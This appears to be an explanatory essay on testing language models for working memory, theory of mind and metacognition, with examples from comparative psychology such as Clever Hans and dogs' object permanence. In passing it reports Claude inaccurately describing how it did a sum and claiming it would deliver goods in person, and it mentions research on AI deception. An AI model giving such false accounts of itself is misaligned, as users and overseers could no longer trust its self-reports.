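# Assessing working memory, theory of mind and metacognition in machine-learned systems

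## Learned systems and the three capacities in question

Researchers assess machine-learned systems to find out whether they have the kinds of mental capacities that psychologists study in people and other animals. An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas a machine-learned system's behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts using data. Researchers therefore cannot look up in a specification whether the system holds information in mind, represents what others believe, or monitors its own knowledge. They test for these capacities instead, mostly with methods from research on children and animals. Most recent tests are of language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions.

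In one test story from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't open it. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 was given this story and asked to complete a sentence in which Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something. It answered "chocolate" in all 1,000 runs. When the unfinished sentence had Sam open the bag and look inside, the model answered "popcorn". Its output thus distinguished Sam's belief from the contents of the bag, as a child must do to pass what psychologists call a false-belief task.

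Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. The prompts covered a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in past studies. Kosinski took seriously the possibility that the ability had emerged as a by-product of language training. Human writing often describes people with differing beliefs, and a system would predict such writing better if it tracked those beliefs.

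The psychologist Tomer Ullman disputed that reading when Kosinski proposed it in an earlier version of the study. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the best model in that version, on a story in which the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam could now see the popcorn, but the model still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as what she believed was inside. Stronger models can avoid a failure like this, and Kosinski's later controls answered part of the objection. When Sam looked into the bag before reading the label, ChatGPT-4 completed the phone call with "popcorn" 88.5% of the time. But Ullman had also argued that doubt could remain even if a future model passed every variant. People judge minds partly by what they know about how behaviour is produced, so one can accept the test for children and still distrust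 it for machines.

That part of the quarrel is not about scores. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two different questions, whether a model gives the answers people give and whether it reaches them by the computation people use. They imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and touches its own head. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot passes, and nobody learns anything about self-recognition in robots or in animals. (Whether a machine could literally have a belief about Sam's belief is a further matter, for the next section.)

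Anyone can read the robot's rule. The same would be true of a small program written for the bag story, with a variable called sam_belief that takes its value from the label and changes if Sam looks inside. A reader could point to the line that stores Sam's belief. ChatGPT-4 has no such line. Its developers chose a type of network and a training procedure, and if the network represents Sam's belief separately from the popcorn actually in the bag, that distinction formed during training and is not labeled.

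### Training and running a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are common strings of characters, rather than on words or letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The tokens need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common type of tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

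In the first stage of training, the network receives text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable, repeating this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, this stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The parameters stop changing once training ends. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that a model does not learn from its later conversations, although the product around it may store notes and paste them into later prompts.

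When someone uses the model, it works on the text in its context window, the stretch of tokens that it can consult when it produces the next one. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and the network revises that list in a series of layers. Every layer has two parts. The first is attention, a weighted look-back. Each layer contains many attention heads, and at each position a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1. It then collects information in those proportions:

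output at position i = a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + … + a(i,i)·v(i)

Here a(i,j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v(j) is the information that the head takes from position j. This is how the numbers for a word come to reflect its context. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the numbers for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and the animal features may drop out if "baseball" came earlier. In the story about Sam, the position after "a bag full of" can draw on "popcorn", "chocolate" and the statement that she didn't look inside, and the answer depends on how much weight the heads give to each and what information they take from it. The second part of the layer, a feed-forward block, transforms the numbers at each position separately.

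Neither part overwrites what was there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each as reading the current list of numbers, computing something from it and adding the result back in:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It carries information between layers, since a late head can read what an early one added. The numbers the network computes from an input, in the stream and elsewhere, are its activations. Unlike the parameters, they change with every input. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text,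 and runs the process again.

After this training, a model continues text, which is different from answering questions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of its outputs. Lin points out that this further training changes the parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter on top of a neutral core. The further training also complicates testing, because two versions of one model can behave quite differently, and a developer may have trained on the kind of test that a psychologist wants to give.

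Many recent models also go through training that rewards them for writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are ordinary tokens that stay in the context window, where the model can attend to them, much as a person uses scratch paper. A model may fail a problem when it must answer immediately but solve it when it can write out steps first, so a test result means little unless the tester reports whether the model did so.

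### What exactly is opaque

Language models are called opaque even though someone who holds the parameters can print every one of them, record every activation and, with enough time, repeat the calculation by hand. Companies keep the parameters of many models secret, but that is a separate problem. Keller and Eisenmann explain the opacity using a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. People understand the hardware of language models well, wrote the software that multiplies the matrices, and chose the training objective. But they mostly don't know what procedure the trained parameters implement, such as the steps that lead from the bag story to "chocolate".

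*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude, the company's own model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two parallel paths that no one had designed, one that approximates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1. The developers could not read the procedure off the parameters without special tools. Even on prompts of only tens of words, those tools captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result.

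Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) have since found something similar for false beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, they studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and identified attention heads about two-thirds of the way through the network that matter when a character's belief is out of date. Largely the same heads matter when a photograph is out of date, or when a Python program has copied a list and then changed the original. The closest thing to sam_belief they found in this model is a signal that something no longer matches the world, whether or not anybody believes it. They do not rule out that other parts of the network deal specifically with beliefs.

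### The three capacities

Working memory is the ability to keep a small amount of information available and use or change it during a task. A shopper uses it to keep a running total in a supermarket. Each new price changes the total, and a chat with a neighbour can make the shopper forget it. Lin, like many engineers, describes the context window as a model's working memory. The comparison is natural, but keeping text available to look back at is different from keeping the right item current while other items change.

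Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to others and to predict their behaviour from them. For example, someone who has moved a housemate's keys from the hook to a drawer uses it to predict that the housemate will try the hook first. Tests rely on false beliefs because, when a belief is true, a subject can predict the behaviour correctly from the facts alone.

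Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive states. A quiz contestant monitors her memory when she judges that an answer won't come to her, and exercises control when she passes on the question as a result. The term also covers introspection, which here means a system's detection or report of its own internal states through access that an outside observer lacks. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was a report about its own processing, but it apparently didn't draw on such access.

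### Performance and competence

Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Voudouris, in a blog post for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, retells a story that the naturalist George Romanes published in the nineteenth century, about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing off the doorpost. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people or learned the trick by trial and error, and all three explanations fit its performance. A slightly different latch would help distinguish them, because a cat that understands latches should cope with it, while a cat that learned by trial and error probably won't. Ullman's transparent bag is the same kind of small change to a test. Ullman also gives an example from arithmetic. If a machine answers a hundred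 easy multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, a score above 99% is the wrong summary, because a general method for multiplying would not break down there.

A system's failure can also mislead, because it may have a cause other than a missing competence. Language models have tended to do badly at sums with long numbers, and Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, trace much of the trouble to the tokenizer. It turns frequent numbers such as 100 into single units, so the digits in a sum like 100100100 + 999999 do not line up. Reducing this problem greatly improves the models' results.

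A capacity is a stable ability that explains success across many tasks, so passing one test is weak evidence for it. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued this in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski. They suspected that developers had trained or engineered the newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, and they asked for tests with "radically different patterns (not just novel particulars)". They suggested that one sign of such training would be a model attributing false beliefs to characters who have none, for instance in a story with a transparent container.

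### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A system that always repeats the label gets every false-belief story right, so a score on those stories alone cannot reveal that symptom. Psychologists address this problem with two measures from signal-detection theory. The hit rate is the share of trials with a target on which the subject reports the target, and the false-alarm rate is the share of trials without a target on which the subject reports one. Here the target is a false belief about the bag. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% in the original story and 95% in the transparent version. This amounts to hit and false-alarm rates that are both near 1, though these are probabilities for a single story and not rates over many.

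Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Suppose a model reads 100 stories with a false belief and 100 without, and reports a false belief in 80 of the first set and 20 of the second. Then z(0.80) is about 0.84, z(0.20) is about −0.84, and the difference between them, d', is about 1.68. A model that reports a false belief equally often in both sets has a d' of 0, however high its hit rate.

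The measure separates the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to say yes. A hit rate of 0.95 with a false-alarm rate of 0.50 gives a d' of about 1.64, almost the same as before, although the share of correct answers has fallen from 80% to 72.5%. The model still tells cases apart about as well, but it answers yes far more readily. The separation is exact only if the subject's internal evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of trial. The formula gives infinity when the hit rate is 1 or the false-alarm rate is 0, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before applying it.

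When the subject gives a graded response, such as a confidence rating, researchers can try every cut-off between yes and no instead of choosing one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen target trial gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-target trial, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three target trials are rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two non-target trials are rated 0.7 and 0.3, the target trial has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the area is about 0.83. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d' of 1.68 corresponds to an area of about 0.88.

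## What it means to say that a machine has a mental capacity

Suppose a woman mentions the prices of her shopping during a long chat with a language model, with gossip in between, and the model gives the right total when she asks. An observer might say that the model has working memory. This could be a behavioural, functional or mechanistic claim, and each needs different evidence.

The behavioural claim is that the model's answers fit the pattern expected of a system that keeps a running total. The functional claim is that some state of the model functions as working memory, in that it carries the current total, changes with each new price and determines the later answer. The mechanistic claim is that the model performs this function in the way people do.

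A model could satisfy the behavioural claim and fail the functional one. Because its context window keeps all the text, it could wait until the question arrives to add up the prices, and still answer correctly without having kept a running total. Another model might compute a new total at each price and hold it in the activations at that position, where later positions can read it. That model would come much closer to satisfying the functional claim. But its old totals would also stay readable, whereas a shopper who updates a total normally loses the old one, so the mechanistic claim would still be false.

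Functional claims about a capacity also depend on how one describes its role. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes this point about functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays in a larger system. Functionalism doesn't settle whether a machine has the state until someone specifies that role. If the role of working memory is described as including holding only a few items and losing them under distraction, a model that never loses anything doesn't meet that description.

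Some ordinary mental words describe more than behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with the search for language in apes, gives deception as an example. To deceive somebody, an agent must mislead them while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. A model's false output is evidence only of the first part, so an experimenter has to establish separately that the model represents the facts accurately.

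### How much of the human mechanism a word requires

Functional claims about machines depend on the assumption that systems with very different structures can have the same capacity. Voudouris and colleagues' cognition thesis is that cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems if they are arranged appropriately. Biologists have already applied cognitive terms to bees and octopuses and, more contentiously, to plants, bacteria and slime moulds. Which arrangements are appropriate is an empirical question, so the thesis doesn't show that any language model has one. But if the thesis is right, the structural differences between a model and a brain aren't enough to show that the model lacks cognition.

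People often infer a claim about a system's mechanism from a claim about its behaviour. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this the ascription fallacy in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in such experiments well, and its makers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a system trained to match human choices will match them, and that many different internal organisations could produce the same match. On one standard decision task, other language models given only information about the task predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

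In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin contrasts the verb "fly", which covers birds, aeroplanes and rockets, with "swim", which most English speakers won't use of a submarine. He thinks mental words differ in the same way. Around 4% of people report little or no mental imagery, yet they do well on tasks that others solve by rotating an object in the mind's eye. We say that they solve these tasks without imagery, rather than with another kind of imagery, because "mental imagery" refers partly to a mechanism. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and nausea is another example. Belief and desire are relatively shallow, since we ascribe them from stable patterns of behaviour and care less about what produces them.

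Even for belief, philosophers disagree about how much the concept requires, and so about whether ChatGPT-4 could literally have had a belief about Sam's belief in the popcorn story. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts and explains what it does, so good performance across many variants of the story would be nearly all the evidence needed. Jerry Fodor held that a belief is an internal representation with a particular content that causes behaviour in the right way, so researchers would have to find a state in the network that represents what Sam thinks and drives the answer. The signal that Sahin and colleagues found in another model also responds to outdated photographs, so it looks too general to be that state by itself. Other theorists think belief requires still more of human psychology, such as discomfort at contrary evidence, and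 on their account ChatGPT-4 almost certainly had no such belief.

### Rich psychological terms

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, sort the psychological words that AI researchers use by how much caution each needs. "Memory" and "reinforcement" have separate histories in computing and psychology, and readers are unlikely to confuse the two senses. "Learning" and "behaviour" belong to both fields but are so broad that there is little reason to object to their use. Shevlin and Halina are concerned about words such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", which they call rich psychological concepts because each is the subject of a long, unresolved scientific debate.

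Shevlin and Halina's first reason for care comes from the debate, which began in 1978, about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists learned from it that an animal could pass a false-belief test by using a rule about behaviour, such as that an agent will go to the container where it saw the food put, and they developed stricter tests in response. An AI researcher who claims "theory of mind" after an easier test is using the term by a lower standard, and researchers in the two fields start to misunderstand each other. Shevlin and Halina praised the work on ToMnet, a small network that passed a false-belief test, but thought psychologists would class what it did as reading behaviour. They added that knowing how a machine reaches its output doesn't remove the problem, because psychologists also disagree about what goes on in people.

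Another reason is that many rich terms carry ethical weight. A paper about "intrinsically motivated agents" may describe only a training signal, but a reader can conclude that the system has its own desires and perhaps some responsibility for what it does. Shevlin and Halina feared moral panics and bad legislation, as well as a loss of funding once the systems disappointed people.

Their last and, they say, most speculative reason is that using a familiar word can obscure something new. In 2019, machine vision outperformed people at some medical imaging tasks, but tiny, deliberate changes to an image could cause errors that no person would make. Calling both human and machine vision "perception" obscures that difference. They suggest that researchers coin new high-level terms for what machines do, as psychologists once coined "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", though they don't propose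 any themselves. They add that such terms might later prove useful for unfamiliar animals such as octopuses.

Part of this sorting of terms is now out of date. "Memory" was safe to use when it meant storage, but engineers now also speak of a model's "working memory", a term that needs about as much care as "theory of mind".

### The argument from brittleness

Many researchers think that no mental word applies to language models in any sense beyond the behavioural. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this position deflationism and its opposite inflationism, and they examine the two most common deflationary arguments. (Shevlin is one of the four authors, and two others work at Google.) One starts from failures like the one Ullman produced with his transparent bag:

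1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails some task of that type.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept the form of the argument but think deflationists apply it too quickly. A failure counts against a capacity only if no other explanation is equally good. For instance, models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also fail in odd, predictable ways without lacking the capacity in question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" and don't notice that it was Noah. Models make a similar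 mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They have answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother even in versions where the mother has just died.

They raise two further difficulties. Deflationists often suspect that a model has seen the test in training, but a new test always resembles old ones to some degree, and nobody has said how much novelty is enough. People's scores also depend on familiar wording. It is also unclear how finely to define the capacity. The more human detail a definition of "theory of mind" includes, the more failures will count against a model having it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded in 2025 that "reasoning" models do not think because they failed on larger versions of logic puzzles. Keller and Eisenmann make the related complaint that this conclusion follows only if thinking is all or nothing.

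Of these replies, the tokenizer explanation is good because researchers can test it separately, by changing how the text is split and seeing whether the model improves, as models did with long sums. The comparison with Moses is weaker, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable than models to the surgeon riddle. An untested explanation for a failure shouldn't restore much confidence that the model has the capacity. The argument can't show that machines in general lack minds, since its conclusion always concerns one capacity in one model, and a later model may pass.

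### The argument from origins

The other deflationary argument would apply even to a model that never failed. In its most familiar form it runs:

1. A model's training, or the way it computes, fully explains its behaviour. It predicts the next token, or it multiplies matrices.
2. An explanation that adds a mental state posits something extra that the behaviour doesn't require.
3. So the behaviour gives us no reason to believe in the mental state.

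According to Grzankowski and colleagues, explaining a language model's output as next-token prediction shows that it lacks mental states only if that explanation competes with one that cites mental states, and is the better of the two. They doubt both conditions. A neuroscientist can in principle explain why someone reached for a glass without mentioning thirst, but few people conclude that thirst had nothing to do with it. Next-token prediction doesn't exclude reasoning either. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to produce the conclusion of a syllogism, and one way to do that is to work it out. Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the next-token explanation is better, because it fits every possible output, including both right and wrong answers to a theory-of-mind question, and so can't be used to predict which answer a model will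 give. The hypothesis that the model has theory of mind makes predictions that can turn out false.

This is a good reply to the slogans, but it does not answer more specific accounts of a model's origins. For example, Pang and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks. Such training would explain the models' success without appeal to theory of mind, and it would predict failure on stories of a different kind. Grzankowski and colleagues also accept that the argument has force against reports of conscious experience, because a model trained on human writing would produce such reports whether or not it experienced anything. Shevlin extends the doubt to what models say about their own mental states in general. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a vending business in its offices, the model said that it would deliver goods in person, wearing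 a blue blazer and a red tie.

A stricter version holds that a system with the wrong history can't have the mental state at all. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that language models produce text without communicative intent, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The argument depends on two premises, that understanding requires such a history and that models lack anything equivalent. Grzankowski and colleagues question both. Cognitive scientists don't agree on what understanding requires, and further training on people's ratings may well teach a model to represent what its readers want. These objections cast doubt on the argument without refuting it, and someone with a worked-out theory on which understanding depends on history can reasonably keep it.

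Stoljar and Zhang offer another deflationist argument, appealing to rationality to conclude that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that the argument fails, and that it also leaves open the possibility that models think purely by association, without being rational.

### Modest inflationism

Grzankowski and colleagues propose treating our ordinary habit of ascribing mental states to models as defeasible evidence, which can justify a conclusion for now but lose its force when more is known. They don't conclude that chatbots have minds like ours. They borrow a thought from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life, you would never doubt that the pen-pal had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change your view merely on learning that it was a machine.

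The proposal covers only mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, belief and desire. It advises caution about consciousness and moral agency, which demand much more. One objection is that if an undemanding theory of belief, such as Fodor's, turned out to be wrong about people, it would be unclear why it should matter that a model satisfies it. The proposal's answer is that the theory would still pick out a real kind of mental state, called F-belief, and that a model could have this state even though it is leaner than human belief.

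The starting evidence is the weak point. Shevlin himself observes that companies now design chatbots to seem human, and that this helps explain why so many users treat them as having minds. People would presumably respond to that design whether or not the chatbots had any mental capacities. The habit is a reason to investigate, but we can't infer much from it about which capacities a model has. F-belief is more useful because it comes with conditions we can check.

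### Van Rooij and Guest's case against machine minds

The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest reject even the modest position. In a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, they warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human thought. According to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they describe three traps. One is to mistake AI systems for minds. They argue that no amount of training could bring these systems to human-level cognition and that the best result would be a "decoy". Another is to mistake prediction for explanation. Sailors had accurate tide tables long before anyone knew what caused the tides, but the tables did not explain them. The last is to assume that scientists can automate theory-making.

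The claim about training goes back to their earlier work. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on human behaviour and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs of a situation s and something a person did in it. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks a humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance:

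Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B(s) is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s, and ε is a margin that may shrink only slowly as situations become more complex. The learning method doesn't have to succeed every time.

The proof that this is intractable, meaning that the work grows unmanageably as situations become more complex, is by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. She could use it on another problem, in which every input comes with a bit, 0 or 1. She knows that either a short, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. To find out which, she would run her method on some samples and test whether the resulting program beat chance on fresh ones. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, so the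 fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems, however impressive they look, will deviate from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, and they extend this conclusion to open-ended capacities such as language and reasoning.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The informal argument is about data on human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any data an efficient process could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function so that nobody could learn the pattern. Human behaviour is highly structured; people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would also imply that no machine could learn to sort bright images from dark ones, which is easy. Guerzhoy acknowledges that this doesn't show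 a machine can learn human behaviour, but the objection is correct, and the theorem leaves that question open.

The point about tide tables doesn't depend on the theorem, and it is a fair warning against treating Centaur's predictions as an explanation of human choice. But it concerns what we can learn about people from models. A machine that kept a running total by a method no human uses would still be keeping the total, even if it explained nothing about human working memory.

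### Testing functional claims without settling consciousness

Psychologists regularly study capacities without deciding whether the subject is conscious of anything. They investigate unconscious perception in people, and comparative psychologists study insects without first agreeing on whether insects feel anything. Human memory for past events seems to involve reliving them, which nobody can check in a bird, so researchers who found a similar ability in scrub jays called it "episodic-like" memory. This name let them describe what the birds remember without claiming anything about the birds' experience.

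One can treat the shopping example the same way. If a model keeps a running total, it should have a state that changes when it reads a price and persists through a stretch of gossip, and altering that state should alter the answer. Shevlin cautions that someone with a demanding theory of mental content may still refuse to call such a state mental. But van Rooij and Grzankowski could run this experiment together and agree on the result.

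## How comparative psychology reasons from behaviour to mind

Nobody disputes that ChatGPT-4 solved most of Kosinski's false-belief tasks. The dispute is over what follows from that. One tempting argument runs:

1. If a system has theory of mind, it will pass this test.
2. The system passed.
3. So the system has theory of mind.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something else may have produced the pass. Logicians call this inference affirming the consequent. Someone makes the same mistake if they conclude from a wet street that it rained, when a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it.

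Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this pattern in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Papers in that field often conclude from a correlation between a network's outputs and human behaviour or brain scans that the network does what people do. This inference would be valid if correlation guaranteed sameness, but Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes that about anything as complex as a brain. Researchers can reasonably believe the reverse, that a network which does what people do will correlate with the human data. Guest and Martin compare two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but you can't learn how the clockwork turns by studying the chip.

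They also complain that researchers apply the reasoning in only one direction. Researchers who count a match with people as a sign of humanlike processing seldom count a mismatch as disproof. If tiny changes to an image cause a network to make errors that people wouldn't, for example, these researchers usually conclude that the network needs different training or a better design.

Inferring a capacity from a passed test is a fallacy only if the pass is treated as proof. Every successful prediction in science has the same logical form as the wet-street example, and scientists still learn from such predictions. Guest and Martin themselves don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. But a researcher who doesn't treat a pass as proof still needs to explain why it is evidence at all.

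### Defeasible inference

Comparative psychologists mostly rely on inference to the best explanation. They argue that the subject passed the test, that the capacity would explain the pass, and that no known rival explanation does so as well, and they conclude that the subject probably has the capacity. Without the claim about rivals, the argument would be fallacious, and most of the experimental work goes into defending that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites the philosopher Julian Reiss, who holds that the strength of a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were.

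Such an inference is defeasible, meaning that further evidence can remove its justification, whereas a valid deductive argument stays valid whatever premises one adds. The philosopher John Pollock called evidence that removes a justification a defeater, and distinguished two kinds. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the person who painted it tells you that it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the conclusion is false. If you notice instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The lamp isn't evidence that the wall isn't red, but a white wall would look red under it too, so the wall's appearance is no longer evidence of its colour.

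### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse called Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, handle fractions and know the calendar. Many people suspected a trick, so in 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined the horse. The commission found no deliberate signalling, and Hans answered strangers even when von Osten was away. This seemed to rule out fraud by von Osten, so it seemed plausible that Hans could do arithmetic.

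Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. In one test, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer but nearly always failed on questions like this. He also did badly when large blinkers hid the questioner from him.

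Pfungst next watched the people. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose, without asking anything. The questioners, including von Osten, had not known they were moving.

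The head movements undercut the original evidence, because they would have produced correct answers whether or not Hans could add. His failure on the whispered sums counted against the claim that he could add, since a horse that could add should have managed them. This is better evidence than his failure with blinkers on, because the blinkers might have bothered him. Hans was remarkably good at reading people's posture.

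Voudouris and colleagues call the case a cornerstone of comparative research and a warning to rule out alternative explanations. It also shows how hard that is. The commission was not careless, and it ruled out the alternative that worried everyone, but it had not thought of the correct one.

### Dogs and the hidden reward

Research on dogs went wrong in the opposite direction. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of objects that have gone out of sight, and psychologists test a demanding form of it with the invisible displacement task. The experimenter hides a reward in a small container while the dog watches, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there, and shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that can work out where the reward went will search behind the screen. Dogs did poorly, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence.

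That argument has a valid form. If dogs had the capacity they would pass, they don't pass, and so they lack it. But its first premise is false as it stands, because a capacity leads to a pass only when the subject also meets the test's auxiliary demands. These are whatever the test requires besides the capacity, such as understanding the instructions or, for the dogs, ignoring the container. Once the premise includes them, the argument supports much less:

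- If the subject has the capacity and meets the auxiliary demands, it passes.
- The subject doesn't pass.
- So it lacks the capacity, or it doesn't meet some auxiliary demand.

Corsin Müller and colleagues reported in 2014 that dogs did worse even at visible displacement, where they can watch the object go to its hiding place, when a container was used. Dogs apparently get distracted by the container and track it instead of the reward. This finding weakened the earlier failures as evidence that dogs lack object permanence, but it didn't show that they have it. Voudouris and colleagues base their conclusion that dogs do have it on later studies that used several independent measures.

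*Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (Voudouris, 2026) sets Müller's paper beside a 1996 study in which dogs failed the task, and treats the long delay before the explanation appeared as evidence that psychologists find it hard to think of plausible alternatives. The mirror test for self-recognition may have misled researchers in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), researchers have linked gorillas' failures to their habit of avoiding eye contact, which gorillas treat as a threat. Dogs also fail the test, but they spend less time sniffing their own urine than other dogs', which suggests that they recognise themselves by smell.

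### Morgan's canon

The best-known safeguard against mistakes like the one about Hans is Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894, ten years before the commission. Under this rule, we may not attribute an action to a "higher" psychical faculty if we can attribute it to a "lower" one. Fitzpatrick's *Against Morgan's Canon* gives the example of a dog that learns to open a latched gate with its nose. Morgan's contemporaries were quick to credit such a dog with reasoning, although it might have learned the trick by trial and error, like Romanes's cat.

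Morgan's reason for preferring lower faculties was evolutionary. Higher faculties develop out of lower ones, so they should be rarer in nature. Most later psychologists have read the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) quotes his warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was often that it had thought what a person would think, and he wanted psychologists to stop defaulting to that explanation. In a 1903 clarification, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* reprints, Morgan allowed higher explanations whenever there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

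Fitzpatrick argues that comparative psychology doesn't need Morgan's canon in any of its current forms. Some behaviourists used the canon to ban mental explanations of animal behaviour, which settles in advance a question that research is supposed to answer. A more common reading makes the explanation that involves lower mental processes the default. This is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to link two events, or an action and its reward, as Pavlov's dogs linked a bell with food. Fitzpatrick objects that data which fit associative learning and reasoning equally well give no reason to conclude that the animal learned by association. A researcher who worries about crediting animals with too much can suspend judgement.

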